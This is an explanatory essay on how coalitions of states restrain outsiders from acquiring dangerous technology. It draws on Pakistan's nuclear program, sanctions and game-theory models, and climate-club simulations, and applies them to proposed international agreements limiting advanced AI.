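# Coalitions that enforce technological restraint against outsiders

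## What a coalition must do to restrain outsiders

Groups of states sometimes give up or limit a dangerous technology and then try to keep other states from getting it. Governments have done this with nuclear weapons for half a century, and some researchers now propose doing the same with the most advanced AI. Much of the difficulty comes from states that never agreed to a limit.

In 1978 France cancelled a contract to build Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. That November the United States and Britain asked other nuclear suppliers to refuse Pakistan the parts it was secretly seeking for that plant and for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*. Most agreed, but Pakistan built the centrifuges anyway. The metallurgist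 A. Q. Khan had stolen the plans from a company in the Netherlands, and Pakistani buyers obtained the inverters that regulate a centrifuge's speed before Britain acted, then learned to copy them, as the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) recounts. Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026) counts Pakistan among the world's nine nuclear-armed states.

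The suppliers had some success. Richard Williamson, an official at the US arms control agency, estimated that they had delayed Pakistan's enrichment program by about two years. *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan* (Williamson, 1981) also describes higher costs and serious design problems. Williamson was not an independent judge of these results, because his agency had initiated nearly all of the diplomacy.

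### Coalitions, outsiders and defectors

Technological restraint means deliberately forgoing or limiting a technology that one could develop. The computer scientist Bill Joy called it "relinquishment" in a 2000 essay. Restraint is more common than people tend to think. Matthijs Maas notes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they undertook or considered, and that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological "death dust" weapons. In many of his cases, governments stopped for their own reasons, such as cost, bureaucratic infighting or worry about the risks.

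Members of a restraint coalition accept limits and act together to extend them to others, which is harder than restraining only themselves. An outsider is a state that has neither joined nor accepted the limits, such as Pakistan, which stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A defector is a member that breaks limits it accepted. Members can consent to inspections as part of the bargain, but an outsider has no obligation to the coalition. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore has members direct their nonproliferation efforts mainly at states outside it.

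Members need not give up the technology themselves. The United States, Britain and France kept their own bombs and restricted only what they sold. This creates a diplomatic problem. The Dutch foreign minister, who supported the American request in 1978, worried that developing countries would call the treaty discriminatory.

One dominant state can also try to enforce restraint by itself. It has to persuade only the target, but it carries the whole burden. The United States acted alone when it cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979, but this didn't stop Pakistan's nuclear program. It couldn't block the supply of parts by itself, because French, Swiss and West German firms were selling them. American diplomats approached foreign governments about 300 times in three years to get those sales stopped. Enforcement was therefore collective, though the United States did most of the prodding. That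 mixture is probably more common than purely unilateral or purely collective enforcement.

### Four means and what they cost

A coalition can restrain outsiders by denying them supplies, penalizing their trade and finance, using force, or offering them a share of the benefits. Each of these requires the coalition to give something up.

Countries that refuse to sell lose exports. A confidential British note from 1978, summarized in Nonpro Archive's *Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* (2023), argued that if Britain stopped exporting inverters to Pakistan, it also had to keep the order from going to another country, or Pakistan would still get its inverters and the British manufacturer would lose the business. West Germany was reluctant to jeopardize its exports. Blocking sales also requires constant monitoring, because buyers hide behind front companies and many useful parts have innocent uses.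 Williamson describes daily contact between American intelligence officers and the diplomats who acted on their reports. With that help, France stopped 9,000 of the 10,000 centrifuge bellows that a French firm had agreed to sell, and Switzerland seized about 500 rotors, the first part of an order for some 6,500.

Trade and financial penalties also hurt the states that impose them, some much more than others. *Brothers in Arms* (Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues, 2023) models world trade with and without the sanctions on Iran in 2012 and on Russia in 2014. In the model, the sanctions reduced welfare (roughly, what people can afford to consume) by 1.9% in Iran and 1.44% in Russia. The average coalition member lost far less, about 0.02% over Iran and 0.12% over Russia. Greece, South Korea and Turkey bore the largest losses over Iran, and Lithuania, Estonia and Ukraine over Russia. By the paper's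 calculation, members would have had to transfer $2.9 billion among themselves to even out the burden of the Iran sanctions, and $4.9 billion for the Russia sanctions.

Acting together can lower or raise the losses that coalition members suffer when they impose penalties. In the Russian case, joint action lowered the members' average loss by 4.5% compared with each acting alone, because Russia had fewer places to sell and cut its prices. In the Iranian case, joint action raised the average loss because the members had embargoed Iranian oil and were all bidding for the same replacement supplies.

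Force is the most expensive way to restrain an outsider. In CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?*, Mark Cancian and Chris Park estimated that the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026 added about $40 billion to US defense costs, including $26.1 billion for munitions. An estimate reported in ABC News' *Iran war costs surpass $48B as lawmakers demand unreleased estimates* (2026) had reached $48.3 billion by November 13. CSIS also counts 13 American deaths, around 40 in Israel, at least 30 in the Gulf states and a reported 1,700 among Iranian civilians. Partners therefore suffer losses too, some of them because they are within range of attack. The campaign had more than one aim (President Trump's threat of January 2 was about Iran's treatment of protesters), so these sums cover more than stopping a nuclear program, but they give a rough idea of what a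 few months of fighting a mid-sized state costs.

A coalition can offer outsiders a share of the benefits, but an outsider that badly wants the technology may ask for a lot. In 1977 Warren Christopher, then acting secretary of state, proposed offering Pakistan fighter jets, economic aid, guaranteed reactor fuel and financing for a French reactor. President Carter balked at much of the package. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter offered $400 million, which General Zia, Pakistan's ruler, dismissed as "peanuts". Washington had already eased its pressure over the bomb by then, so this was not purely an offer of money for restraint. Zia also wanted a guarantee against attack from India, and a promise like that could commit a coalition to fight a war. For AI, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, a research group that wants a halt to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans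 at nearly all cognitive work), suggests letting states that join use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes.

### Free-riding on restraint and on punishment

Since all of this is a burden, each state has a reason to leave it to the others. Suppose ten states each decide whether to hold back from a technology. A state that holds back gives up 3 units of benefit but provides 1 unit to each of the ten, including itself. If all ten hold back, each ends up with 10 − 3 = 7. If only one state does not hold back, it ends up with 9, because it benefits from the restraint of the other nine without giving anything up. This is called free-riding. Every state has the same incentive to free-ride, and if they all do, they all end up with 0.

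The other nine can punish the violator by cutting trade. Each one that does so takes 0.5 from the violator and loses 0.2 itself. If all nine do it, the violator falls from 9 to 4.5, which leaves it worse off than the 7 it would have had by holding back. But any one of the nine could avoid the 0.2 loss by continuing to trade, and the other eight would still take away 4, twice what the violator gained by cheating. Keeping the restraint oneself but leaving others to punish violators is called second-order free-riding. If five of the nine do this, the remaining four take away only 2, exactly what the violator gained, and the penalty no longer deters cheating.

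Gerard Smith, Carter's envoy on nonproliferation, ran into something close to this in November 1979. He met senior British, French, Dutch and West German officials to urge a tougher line on Pakistan and reported "little enthusiasm" for following the American position. France had already given up its reprocessing contract and Britain had banned inverter exports. Neither was keen to pay for more pressure on top. (Some of the reluctance may have been honest doubt that pressure would work.)

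Monitoring outsiders raises the same problem, because somebody has to do it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects the expense to deter small states in particular, since it is large relative to their economies, and to be most burdensome early on, when there are many states to watch and few members to share the work. A penalty, together with any benefits on offer, must also be large enough to make joining worth more to an outsider than staying out. Game theorists write this requirement as an inequality called the participation condition.

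### Why one outsider can be enough

In the example, every state's restraint is worth the same amount. That fits pollution fairly well, since a country that keeps emitting does harm roughly in proportion to its emissions, but it fits badly when a technology gives its holder power over others or lets a single holder harm everyone.

First, outsiders may pursue a technology because they fear losing power to a rival. Pakistan's leaders decided to seek the bomb after losing a war to India in 1971, and India set off a nuclear explosion in 1974. In 1979 the Indian prime minister, Morarji Desai, said that if he found Pakistan ready to test a bomb he would act at once "to smash it". Each government was afraid of being the one without the weapon, and neither was free-riding in the sense of the example. Barnett (2026) likewise argues in *The Closing Window* that a state that slows its AI development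 alone risks falling behind its rivals. Coalition members can have the same fear. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that they may drop the agreement and join the race if they are not sure they can stop an outsider's project.

An outsider that succeeds may also start to supply others. Khan's network later spread nuclear weapons technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, so failing to keep the technology from one country made it harder to keep it from others.

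The payoffs are different when one holder of the technology can harm everyone. Suppose each state that holds back gives up 3, and gains 10 if all ten states hold back but nothing if even one does not. If nine hold back and the tenth goes ahead, each of the nine loses 3. A tenth state that accepted these numbers would not want to go ahead, because it would end up with 0 instead of 7. An outsider that goes ahead must therefore think the danger is smaller than the members do, or the prize larger. This seems to put the members at a disadvantage, because penalties can change what an outsider earns but don't settle a disagreement about risk.

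Barnett, who works at the same institute as the MIRI team, expects such disagreement over AI and argues that a coalition could not repair a failure afterwards. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialized processors to train a leading model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. A coalition would therefore have to stop such training everywhere. Barnett accepts that members might manage a small number of holdouts through diplomatic or economic pressure or the threat of force. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) likewise assumes that some much less capable states stay out at first and that members press them to sign. Both approaches depend on the holdouts not getting far with what they already have.

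### Size, capability and cohesion

A coalition's size, capability, and cohesion affect whether it can hold outsiders back. Size is the number of members and their share of the world economy. Capability is control of what outsiders need. Cohesion is the members' willingness to keep enforcing when it costs them money or gets in the way of other aims.

A coalition's capability depends a good deal on which countries join, not just how many, and the same country can matter much more against one target than another. Using their sanctions model, Chowdhry and colleagues find that if every country in the world had applied the same measures, Iran's loss would have risen from 1.9% to 4.88% and Russia's from 1.44% to 2.49%. The actual coalitions, which left out most of the world's states, therefore caused about 39% and 58% of the loss that a global coalition could have. Adding China alone would have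 raised Iran's loss by nearly 75% and Russia's by about 22%.

A handful of members might be enough to control the supply of AI chips, at least for now. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all AI processors, and three companies dominate the specialized memory. The MIRI Technical Governance Team concludes that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could make it virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. This conclusion is about what the coalition could do, and it assumes that the United States and China would stay united despite their rivalry.

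Competing interests weakened the effort to keep Pakistan from getting the bomb. Britain chose not to approach the Soviet Union about inverters, even though the Soviets belonged to the suppliers' group, because British officials doubted that they cared more about nonproliferation than about their interests in Pakistan. The United States, the leading enforcer, also wavered. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it wanted Pakistan's friendship more than its restraint, and CIA analysts reported that Pakistani officials thought the United States was "reconciled" to their having the bomb. A larger coalition brings in more competing interests. Barnett thinks that an AI agreement could plausibly start with the United States and China each bringing in its allies, and that this would get harder in a more multipolar world, where no single state or bloc can dictate to the rest.

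No coalition has yet enforced a limit on advanced AI, so the evidence on how much of each property it would need is indirect. Game theory gives exact thresholds, but only for payoffs the theorist assumes. Economists have simulated climate clubs, groups of states that share a carbon price and put tariffs on states without one, and experimenters have watched people in laboratories decide whether to join and whether to punish. Sanctions statistics cover real governments. Export controls on nuclear technology and AI chips are closer to what an AI coalition would do, as are preventive strikes, which are attacks meant to stop a capability before it becomes an immediate threat. Other evidence comes from draft AI treaties, which no state has had to follow, and data on how fast AI spreads. Maas points out that the historical record is biased, because people remember dangerous weapons and failed arms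 control but pay little attention to technologies that nobody built. Pakistan's bomb may therefore get more attention than it should. Even so, Maas is not especially hopeful about AI, because it lacks many of the features that made earlier bans on weapons possible.

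## Game theory: when a group can afford to punish

The participation condition has four terms. Staying out brings an outsider a gain, G, which is whatever the technology is worth to that state. It also brings a probability, p, that the coalition will impose a penalty, P. Joining brings benefits, B, such as access to shared facilities. The outsider joins if:

G < p × P + B

Supply controls lower G by making the technology slower and more expensive to get. Sanctions and force raise P, better intelligence raises p, and shared benefits raise B.

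The penalty usually depends on how many states impose it. Suppose there are twenty states, and an outsider gains 10 by going ahead. Each coalition member would impose a penalty of 2, and there is a 50% chance that the penalties come, so each member adds 1 to the outsider's expected loss. Membership is worth 2.5. With n members, the outsider joins if 10 < n + 2.5, so seven members are too few (9.5) and the coalition needs eight (10.5). The next outsider then faces nine members and has even more reason to join, and this continues until all twenty states have joined.

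The same arithmetic applies to leaving. A state gains by leaving a coalition of eight, because only seven members remain to punish it, but loses by leaving a coalition of nine, because eight remain. The tipping point is therefore at eight or nine members. Smaller coalitions dissolve and larger ones grow. Both extremes, with no states in or all states in, are stable, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

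The tipping point is very sensitive to these numbers. If the chance of a penalty falls from 50% to 25%, the coalition needs sixteen members to attract the next one, rather than eight. If instead the outsider's gain doubles to 20, the coalition needs eighteen. An outsider that gains more than 21.5 will stay out even if the other nineteen states all punish it. Outsiders differ in how much they want a technology, so a coalition could win over nearly everyone and still face a holdout like Pakistan. Members differ too. China alone would have added a great deal to the sanctions on Iran, for example, so n is better read as a measure of what the members control than as a head count.

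All of this takes for granted that the members would carry out the penalty, and much of the theory is about whether they would.

### Why treaties without penalties stay small

The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in treaties that cover shared environmental resources and that no outside authority can enforce. In the ten-state example from the previous section, a state that holds back gives up 3 and provides 1 to each of the ten, including itself. If four states hold back together, each gets 4 − 3 = 1. If one of them leaves, the other three would only break even by continuing, so they stop, and the state that left gets 0 instead of 1. Five states that hold back get 2 each, but a state that leaves this group gets 4, because the remaining four still gain by continuing. The coalition therefore stops at four members. The ten states together get 28 out of a possible 70, and most of the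 28 goes to the six outsiders.

Adding more states doesn't enlarge the stable coalition, which still has four members when there are 200 states with the same costs and benefits. Barrett (1994) used two models to reach the general conclusion that treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. In one, the number of members, the terms of the treaty and the behavior of outsiders all depend on one another. In the other, countries play the same game repeatedly, and Barrett rules out any punishment that they would later agree to call off. This restriction matters for enforcement because states will be tempted to cancel a penalty that hurts them as well as its target.

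The number of countries that can cooperate fully depends on the problem. In *A Theory of International Co-operation*, Barrett (1998) found that three can be too many for some problems, while even 200 can manage it on others. In the ten-state example, raising the cost of holding back from 3 to 9 brings all ten states in, because nine would only break even without the tenth. But each state then gains only 1, so in this simple game broad coalitions form when there is little to gain from them.

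If a state leaves one of these treaties, the other members can respond only by ending their own restraint. This is a poor threat when the technology is dangerous, because carrying it out means building what they wanted to prevent.

### Trade sanctions and the minimum number of members

Members can also threaten to restrict trade with outsiders. In *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997), countries that supply a public good also trade with one another, and this threat can sustain full cooperation if it is credible. Every country then joins, so nobody has to restrict trade. Without the threat, the countries supply less of the public good than would be best for all of them.

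The result depends on a minimum participation clause, under which the treaty takes effect only once a certain number of countries have signed. In the twenty-state example, a state that joins when there are only three or four members makes a sacrifice and gets little in return. If the treaty requires nine members, a state gives up nothing by signing early, because it isn't bound until nine have signed, and by then the coalition is past its tipping point. The clause lets states move from one stable outcome to the other without any of them having to go first.

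Even states that would like to free-ride agree to minimum participation clauses. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice model countries that choose the minimum before deciding whether to sign. In the model, some but not all countries form a coalition, and the clause holds it together. This result fits the fact that most environmental treaties have such a clause.

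The threat itself may be harder to arrange. In a later article, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), Barrett warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. Differences between countries cause further trouble. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modeled two groups of countries with different demand for fuel and different exposure to environmental damage. For some values, the threat of an embargo stabilized a global agreement that would otherwise have collapsed. For others it was unnecessary, had no effect or made things worse. The 1997 result therefore shows that sanctions can hold a large coalition together, but not that they usually will. (William Nordhaus later put actual trade and emissions figures into a model of this kind.)

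### Punishing only when enough others will

A group can settle who punishes in much the same way that a minimum participation clause settles who joins. The best-known model of this comes from the study of human evolution. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (2010), Boyd, Gintis and Bowles wanted to explain how punishment could have started among early humans, when anyone who punished alone would have suffered badly for it.

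In one model, people meet in groups of 18 and stay together for 25 rounds on average. At the start, those who are willing to punish send a signal. Signaling sets the sender back enough that bluffers end up worse off. Each punisher then counts the others who signaled. If there are enough of them, the punishers cooperate and jointly punish anyone who doesn't. If there are too few, they do nothing, and they have lost only what they gave up to signal. Everyone else defects at first but cooperates after being punished.

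Each punisher's loss falls steeply as more people take part. If a lone punisher loses 1 unit, two lose a quarter each and four lose a sixteenth each, so the total loss from punishing one free-rider drops from 1 to a half and then to a quarter. Boyd and colleagues justify this by noting that a greatly outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt anyone.

Suppose cooperation produces twice what cooperators put in. Punishers who are willing to act in groups of three or fewer die out, because they lose more by punishing than they gain, even when they succeed. If they wait for a group of at least four, there are two stable outcomes, one with no punishers and one in which punishers and others coexist. Punishers have to be fairly common before their numbers grow, and the more partners each one insists on, the more common they have to be. But a minimum of four punishers out of 18 achieves about two thirds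 of the gains that higher minimums would bring.

The model also covers second-order free-riding, in which people cooperate but leave the punishing to others. Punishers do better than others only in groups with exactly the minimum number of punishers, because punishment there stops if any one of them drops out. In a group with more than the minimum, each punisher would be better off leaving the punishing to the rest. Boyd and colleagues added people who cooperate whenever enough punishers have signaled but who never punish. These people replaced the ordinary defectors, and the share of punishers stayed about the same. A coalition can therefore include some states that don't enforce, as long as the enforcing states know that the coalition would fail without them.

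Two of the assumptions fit states poorly. When punishers are very rare, they can spread only if group members are somewhat related, about as closely as people in foraging bands, and if the benefit of cooperation is large enough (four times its cost, in one calculated case). States have no equivalent of this relatedness, unless alliances count.

The evolutionary model's steep fall in each punisher's losses as others join is also doubtful. In that model, a second punisher cuts the first one's losses by 75%. In the sanctions model of Chowdhry and colleagues, acting together cut the members' losses by only 4.5% when they sanctioned Russia and not at all when they sanctioned Iran. Without the steep fall, punishers would have to be much more common for punishment to last.

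### When the target can punish back

In Boyd and colleagues' model, only cooperators could punish. McCabe and Rand (2014) gave defectors the same ability in *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators*. Cooperators who punished together could still spread among defectors who didn't punish, but not among defectors who also punished together. Once both sides had the option, punishment gave neither an advantage. People in laboratory games do sometimes pay to punish cooperators.

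For a restraint coalition, the equivalent is an outsider that responds to sanctions with its own. Suppose the outsiders in the twenty-state example band together, and each imposes on every member the same expected penalty of 1 that each member imposes on them. A state that joins n members escapes their penalties but faces penalties from the other 19 − n outsiders. It joins if 10 < n + 2.5 − (19 − n), which requires fourteen members instead of eight. If one powerful outsider, acting alone, can make each new member expect to lose 3, the coalition needs eleven members.

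In *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, Hauser, Nowak and Rand studied players who often try strategies at random. If only cooperators can punish, and the punishment is effective enough, cooperating is advantageous. If anyone can punish anyone, players choosing at random punish cooperators as often as defectors, the two effects cancel, and cooperation does no better than it would without punishment. This result matters less for states, which seldom impose sanctions at random.

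*Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) gives more encouraging results for punishment. Its model allowed all 65 possible strategies, including paying into a fund that punishes cooperators. When players couldn't see which funds existed, adding these hostile funds reduced cooperation by about 6%. When players could see the funds, cooperation survived. About 23% of players paid into the fund that punishes defectors, and most of the rest cooperated whenever that fund was present.

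Supporting the fund costs 0.7, and cooperation brings each player a net gain of 2. The share of players who don't support the fund settles where supporters and non-supporters earn the same. In groups of five, that share is (0.7 / 2)^(1/4), or about 77%. A group cooperates if it contains at least one supporter, which happens with probability 1 − 0.77⁵, or about 73% of the time. If a fund needs two supporters to operate, the share of supporters rises to about 43% and groups cooperate 72% of the time.

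This helps coalitions that announce their penalties in advance, since outsiders can adjust before anyone has to punish them. But García and Traulsen tested whether the arrangement could withstand a single player switching to the hostile fund. That player loses because the fine exceeds what it saves by not contributing. A large state, or a bloc that changes sides together, is a much harder test. The model also assumes that a fund works as intended once it exists.

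### Rival great powers as joint enforcers

The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in the Cold War, but both tried to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, built a model to explain why. Some scholars describe the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a grand bargain, which most states accept because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers. Others describe it as a cartel, which the nuclear powers impose on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman argue that it has to be both. A few states want the bomb whatever others do, and only the superpowers acting together can stop them. But coercion takes substantial resources, so the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply voluntarily.

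Suppose, for example, that each superpower gains 10 from a world with few nuclear states, and that coercing one holdout means a loss of 4. A superpower acting alone comes out ahead if it has to coerce no more than two holdouts. Two superpowers that split the losses equally come out ahead with up to four, when each loses 8. With ten holdouts, they would lose 40 between them, so neither would act. A large coalition of willing members therefore helps even if most of them never punish anyone, because it leaves fewer states to coerce.

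The superpowers colluded partly to share the burden of enforcement and partly to avoid being exploited by each other. If only one put pressure on a state, the other would still benefit from that state's restraint and might gain it as an ally. In Coe and Vaynman's account, both became willing to enforce the regime after seeing how difficult their own allies became with nuclear weapons, as France did within NATO and China did with the Soviet Union. They support the theory with documents from the treaty's negotiation and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had doubted.

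Historians have questioned parts of this. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), a collection of reviews, Leopoldo Nuti argues that the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany, not China, and that the superpowers cooperated because each could now destroy the other. If Nuti is right, rivals may need to feel vulnerable to each other, and not just have trouble with allies, before they will enforce restraint together.

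Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, finds the argument convincing but points out that it was designed for a world with two superpowers. She asks what would happen if the United States could no longer pay for enforcement, and whether China would want to collude as the Soviet Union did. The Quincy Institute's more recent *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes a looming three-way arms race between the United States, China and Russia, and great-power competition that is eroding the whole nonproliferation system. A third great power also makes exploitation harder to prevent, because if any two punish a state, the third might befriend it.

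### When self-interest favors a moratorium

A state that expects a technology to be dangerous to itself has less to gain from it, so G is smaller and the coalition needs less punishment to deter it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculated how large the danger must be for states to choose to stop developing superintelligence without outside pressure. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

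Roussel and colleagues model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each either race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If either state loses control, both lose C, which can be larger than 1.

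A state pauses, provided its rival does too, if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−a)) × q − 1

Here q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and a is the boost from racing. The boost equals 0.15 divided by σ, a measure of technological uncertainty. A state pauses even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^a − 1) × q − 1

With a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) and low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the formulas give these thresholds:

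| Position of the state | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | C of 1.6 or more | C of 8.9 or more |
| Frontrunner with a 90% chance of winning | Any C | C of 1.0 or more |
| Laggard with a 10% chance of winning | C of 3.7 or more | C of 16.8 or more |

Two evenly matched states both race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it trusts the other to do the same. Above 8.9, both pause even without trust. Both thresholds fall when there is less to win, to 0.8 and 5.9 if W is 0.7. They also fall when there is more uncertainty about the technology, to 0.8 and 2.2 if σ is 0.2 and W is 1.

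The unequal case is closest to the problem of a coalition and an outsider. If C is 2, the frontrunner pauses whatever happens, and the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". Their model has no penalties, but its payoffs show how large one would have to be. The laggard gets 0.10 by pausing and 0.18 by racing, so an expected penalty of a little over 0.08 would stop it. A laggard that saw no danger would get 0.28 by racing, and the penalty would have to be more than twice as large. These payoffs are measured in units of the value of winning a race for supremacy, and 8% of that could be more than any trade sanction can take away.

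If both states pause in this model, one of them still wins safely and receives the payoff of 1. The model therefore fits an agreement to develop superintelligence slowly and carefully better than an agreement never to develop it. A state that had to give up superintelligence permanently would also lose that payoff, so it would presumably need more persuading.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising and that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite open letters, opinion polls, new government safety institutes and the declaration 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. These are signs of concern, but none committed a government to stop developing anything, and we can't tell from them whether any government puts C above 1.6.

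### What the models leave out

The participation condition leaves out time, which matters a great deal for a technology that gives its holder power. Suppose that the penalties in the twenty-state example are spread evenly over ten years, and that the outsider needs three years to finish the technology, after which it is strong enough to make the members stop punishing it. It would then bear only 30% of the penalty. The coalition would need more than 25 members to deter it, but the example has only twenty states. Roussel and colleagues also treat the race as a single decision. They suggest that in a longer game, pausing might make sense only until the fear of being overtaken outweighs the value of more safety work.

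They leave out other factors that would probably make restraint harder. They expect the range in which a moratorium is rational to shrink when there are more than two states. The race in their model ends when one state succeeds, but a real loser might go on to build its own system and risk losing control of it. They also assume that both states hold the same view of the danger, which a real outsider may not share.

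Nearly all of these models treat a state as one actor with fixed aims. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government faces an election every four years and may put winning it ahead of the country's long-term interests. A coalition can therefore drop below its tipping point without any member formally leaving, as the American change of priorities over Pakistan suggests.

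## Economic simulation: what climate clubs show about size and penalties

Economists can put real figures into the participation condition for carbon emissions, which nobody can do for most technologies. They know roughly what each country emits, what it would lose by emitting less and what it sells to whom, so they can measure an outsider's gain and its penalty, both in dollars a year. That makes the climate club, with its shared carbon price and its tariffs on non-members, the best-quantified model of a coalition that penalizes outsiders. No group of states has set up a full climate club.

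A carbon price is a charge on each ton of carbon dioxide, usually imposed through a tax or a market in emission permits. A government that considers only its own citizens will set the price too low, because most of the harm from its emissions falls on other countries. In the simplest version of the theory, its price equals its share of the world economy times the worldwide harm from a ton. With ten equal countries, each charges a tenth of what would be best for all ten. Using the actual sizes of economies, *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) puts the average price at about 12% of the price that would be best for the world.

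### A small tariff on everything

Nordhaus models a world of 15 regions, each of which can join the club or stay out. Members must raise their carbon price to an agreed target. Outsiders keep their low price, but every member puts the same percentage tariff on everything it buys from them. He tests 44 combinations of four target prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton, each equal to the assumed worldwide harm from a ton of emissions) and eleven tariffs (0% to 10%). For each combination, a computer searches for a coalition that no region or group of regions would gain by changing. Outsiders don't retaliate, because Nordhaus assumes that governments would first rewrite trade law to allow these tariffs and forbid any response to them.

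Suppose the target is $25, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. If it joins, it spends $11.9 billion a year on cutting emissions instead of $0.3 billion, and the extra cuts spare it only $3.4 billion in climate damage. Joining therefore costs it a net $8.2 billion a year. A 4% tariff on outsiders makes joining the better choice, because the United States loses $15.6 billion to the members' tariffs if it stays out and gains $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders if it joins.

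| Net benefit to the United States, in billions of dollars a year | If it stays out | If it joins | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | 7.0 | −1.2 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | −8.6 | 35.5 | 44.1 |

In the participation condition, G is 8.2, P is 15.6, B is 36.7, and the penalty is certain. B is large because a small tariff benefits the country that imposes it. Foreign sellers lower their prices to keep customers, and the government collects the tariff revenue. The sanctions on Iran and Russia, by contrast, hurt the average member. Nordhaus's tariff eliminates second-order free-riding because each member gains by imposing it.

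But this benefit shrinks as outsiders join. Once none are left, the benefit is gone and only the threat of tariffs holds the club together. Nordhaus calculates that if the United States were the only outsider, a 2% tariff would cost it $10 billion a year. Staying out would save it $8.2 billion, so it would still join.

Without a tariff, no region joins at any of the four prices. Nordhaus also started the model from the original membership of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for rich countries but had no penalty for staying out. Every simulation ended with no cooperation.

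When the club's target carbon price is $25 a ton, a 1% tariff brings in nine of the 15 regions, and 2% or 3% is enough to bring in all of them. At $50, a 5% tariff achieves more than 90% of the possible gains, although two regions stay out even at 6%. At $100, even a 10% tariff doesn't bring in every region. With medium tariffs, the average global carbon price is lower when the club aims for $100 than when it aims for $50.

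This happens because the gain from staying out grows much faster than the target price. Take a country that suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage. By itself it would charge $2.50 a ton if each ton does $25 of harm worldwide, and $10 if each ton does $100. To join, it has to raise its price to the full $25 or $100, an increase of $22.50 or $90. At the higher price it must cut four times as much, and each ton is about four times as expensive to avoid, so it loses sixteen times as much by joining. For the United States, the loss would rise from $8.2 billion to about $131 billion. A given tariff costs an outsider the same amount in both cases. Once some regions decide to pay the tariff instead of joining, the club is smaller and its tariffs affect less of each outsider's trade, so more regions stay out.

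Regions also differ in how often they join. Across the 40 combinations that include a tariff, the European Union joins in 83%, the United States in 70%, China in 63%, India in 53% and South Africa in 45%. The regions that join least often tend to have carbon-intensive economies, which makes joining expensive, or to trade little, which means the tariff hurts them less.

### Retaliation and the choice of founders

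In reality, outsiders would probably retaliate. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) include retaliation in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, using a model with 19 countries and regions and 18 industries. A few founders commit first, and everyone else then decides whether to join. Members tax trade with outsiders at the rates that benefit members most, typically around 17%, and outsiders do the same to members. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour look for the highest carbon price at which every country still joins.

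| Founders | Founders' share of world output | Highest price that brings everyone in | Cut in global emissions | Share of the ideal cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 26% | $36 a ton | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and United States | 46% | $53 a ton | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, United States and China | 64% | $89 a ton | 28.0% | 68% |

The ideal cut is 41.0%, which would require a worldwide price of $156 a ton. Adding China as a founder raises the achievable price by $36, compared with $17 for the United States, even though China's economy was the smaller of the two in the 2014 data. This may be partly because founders don't need persuading, and China, which produced more than a quarter of the world's emissions, would otherwise be one of the harder countries to persuade.

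When the EU and the United States start the club at $53, Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join, because they trade heavily with the founders. Russia joins in the second round, Japan in the fourth, China in the fifth, and Australia and India last. Each round increases the losses from staying out. Eventually every country joins, so none has to pay the tariffs.

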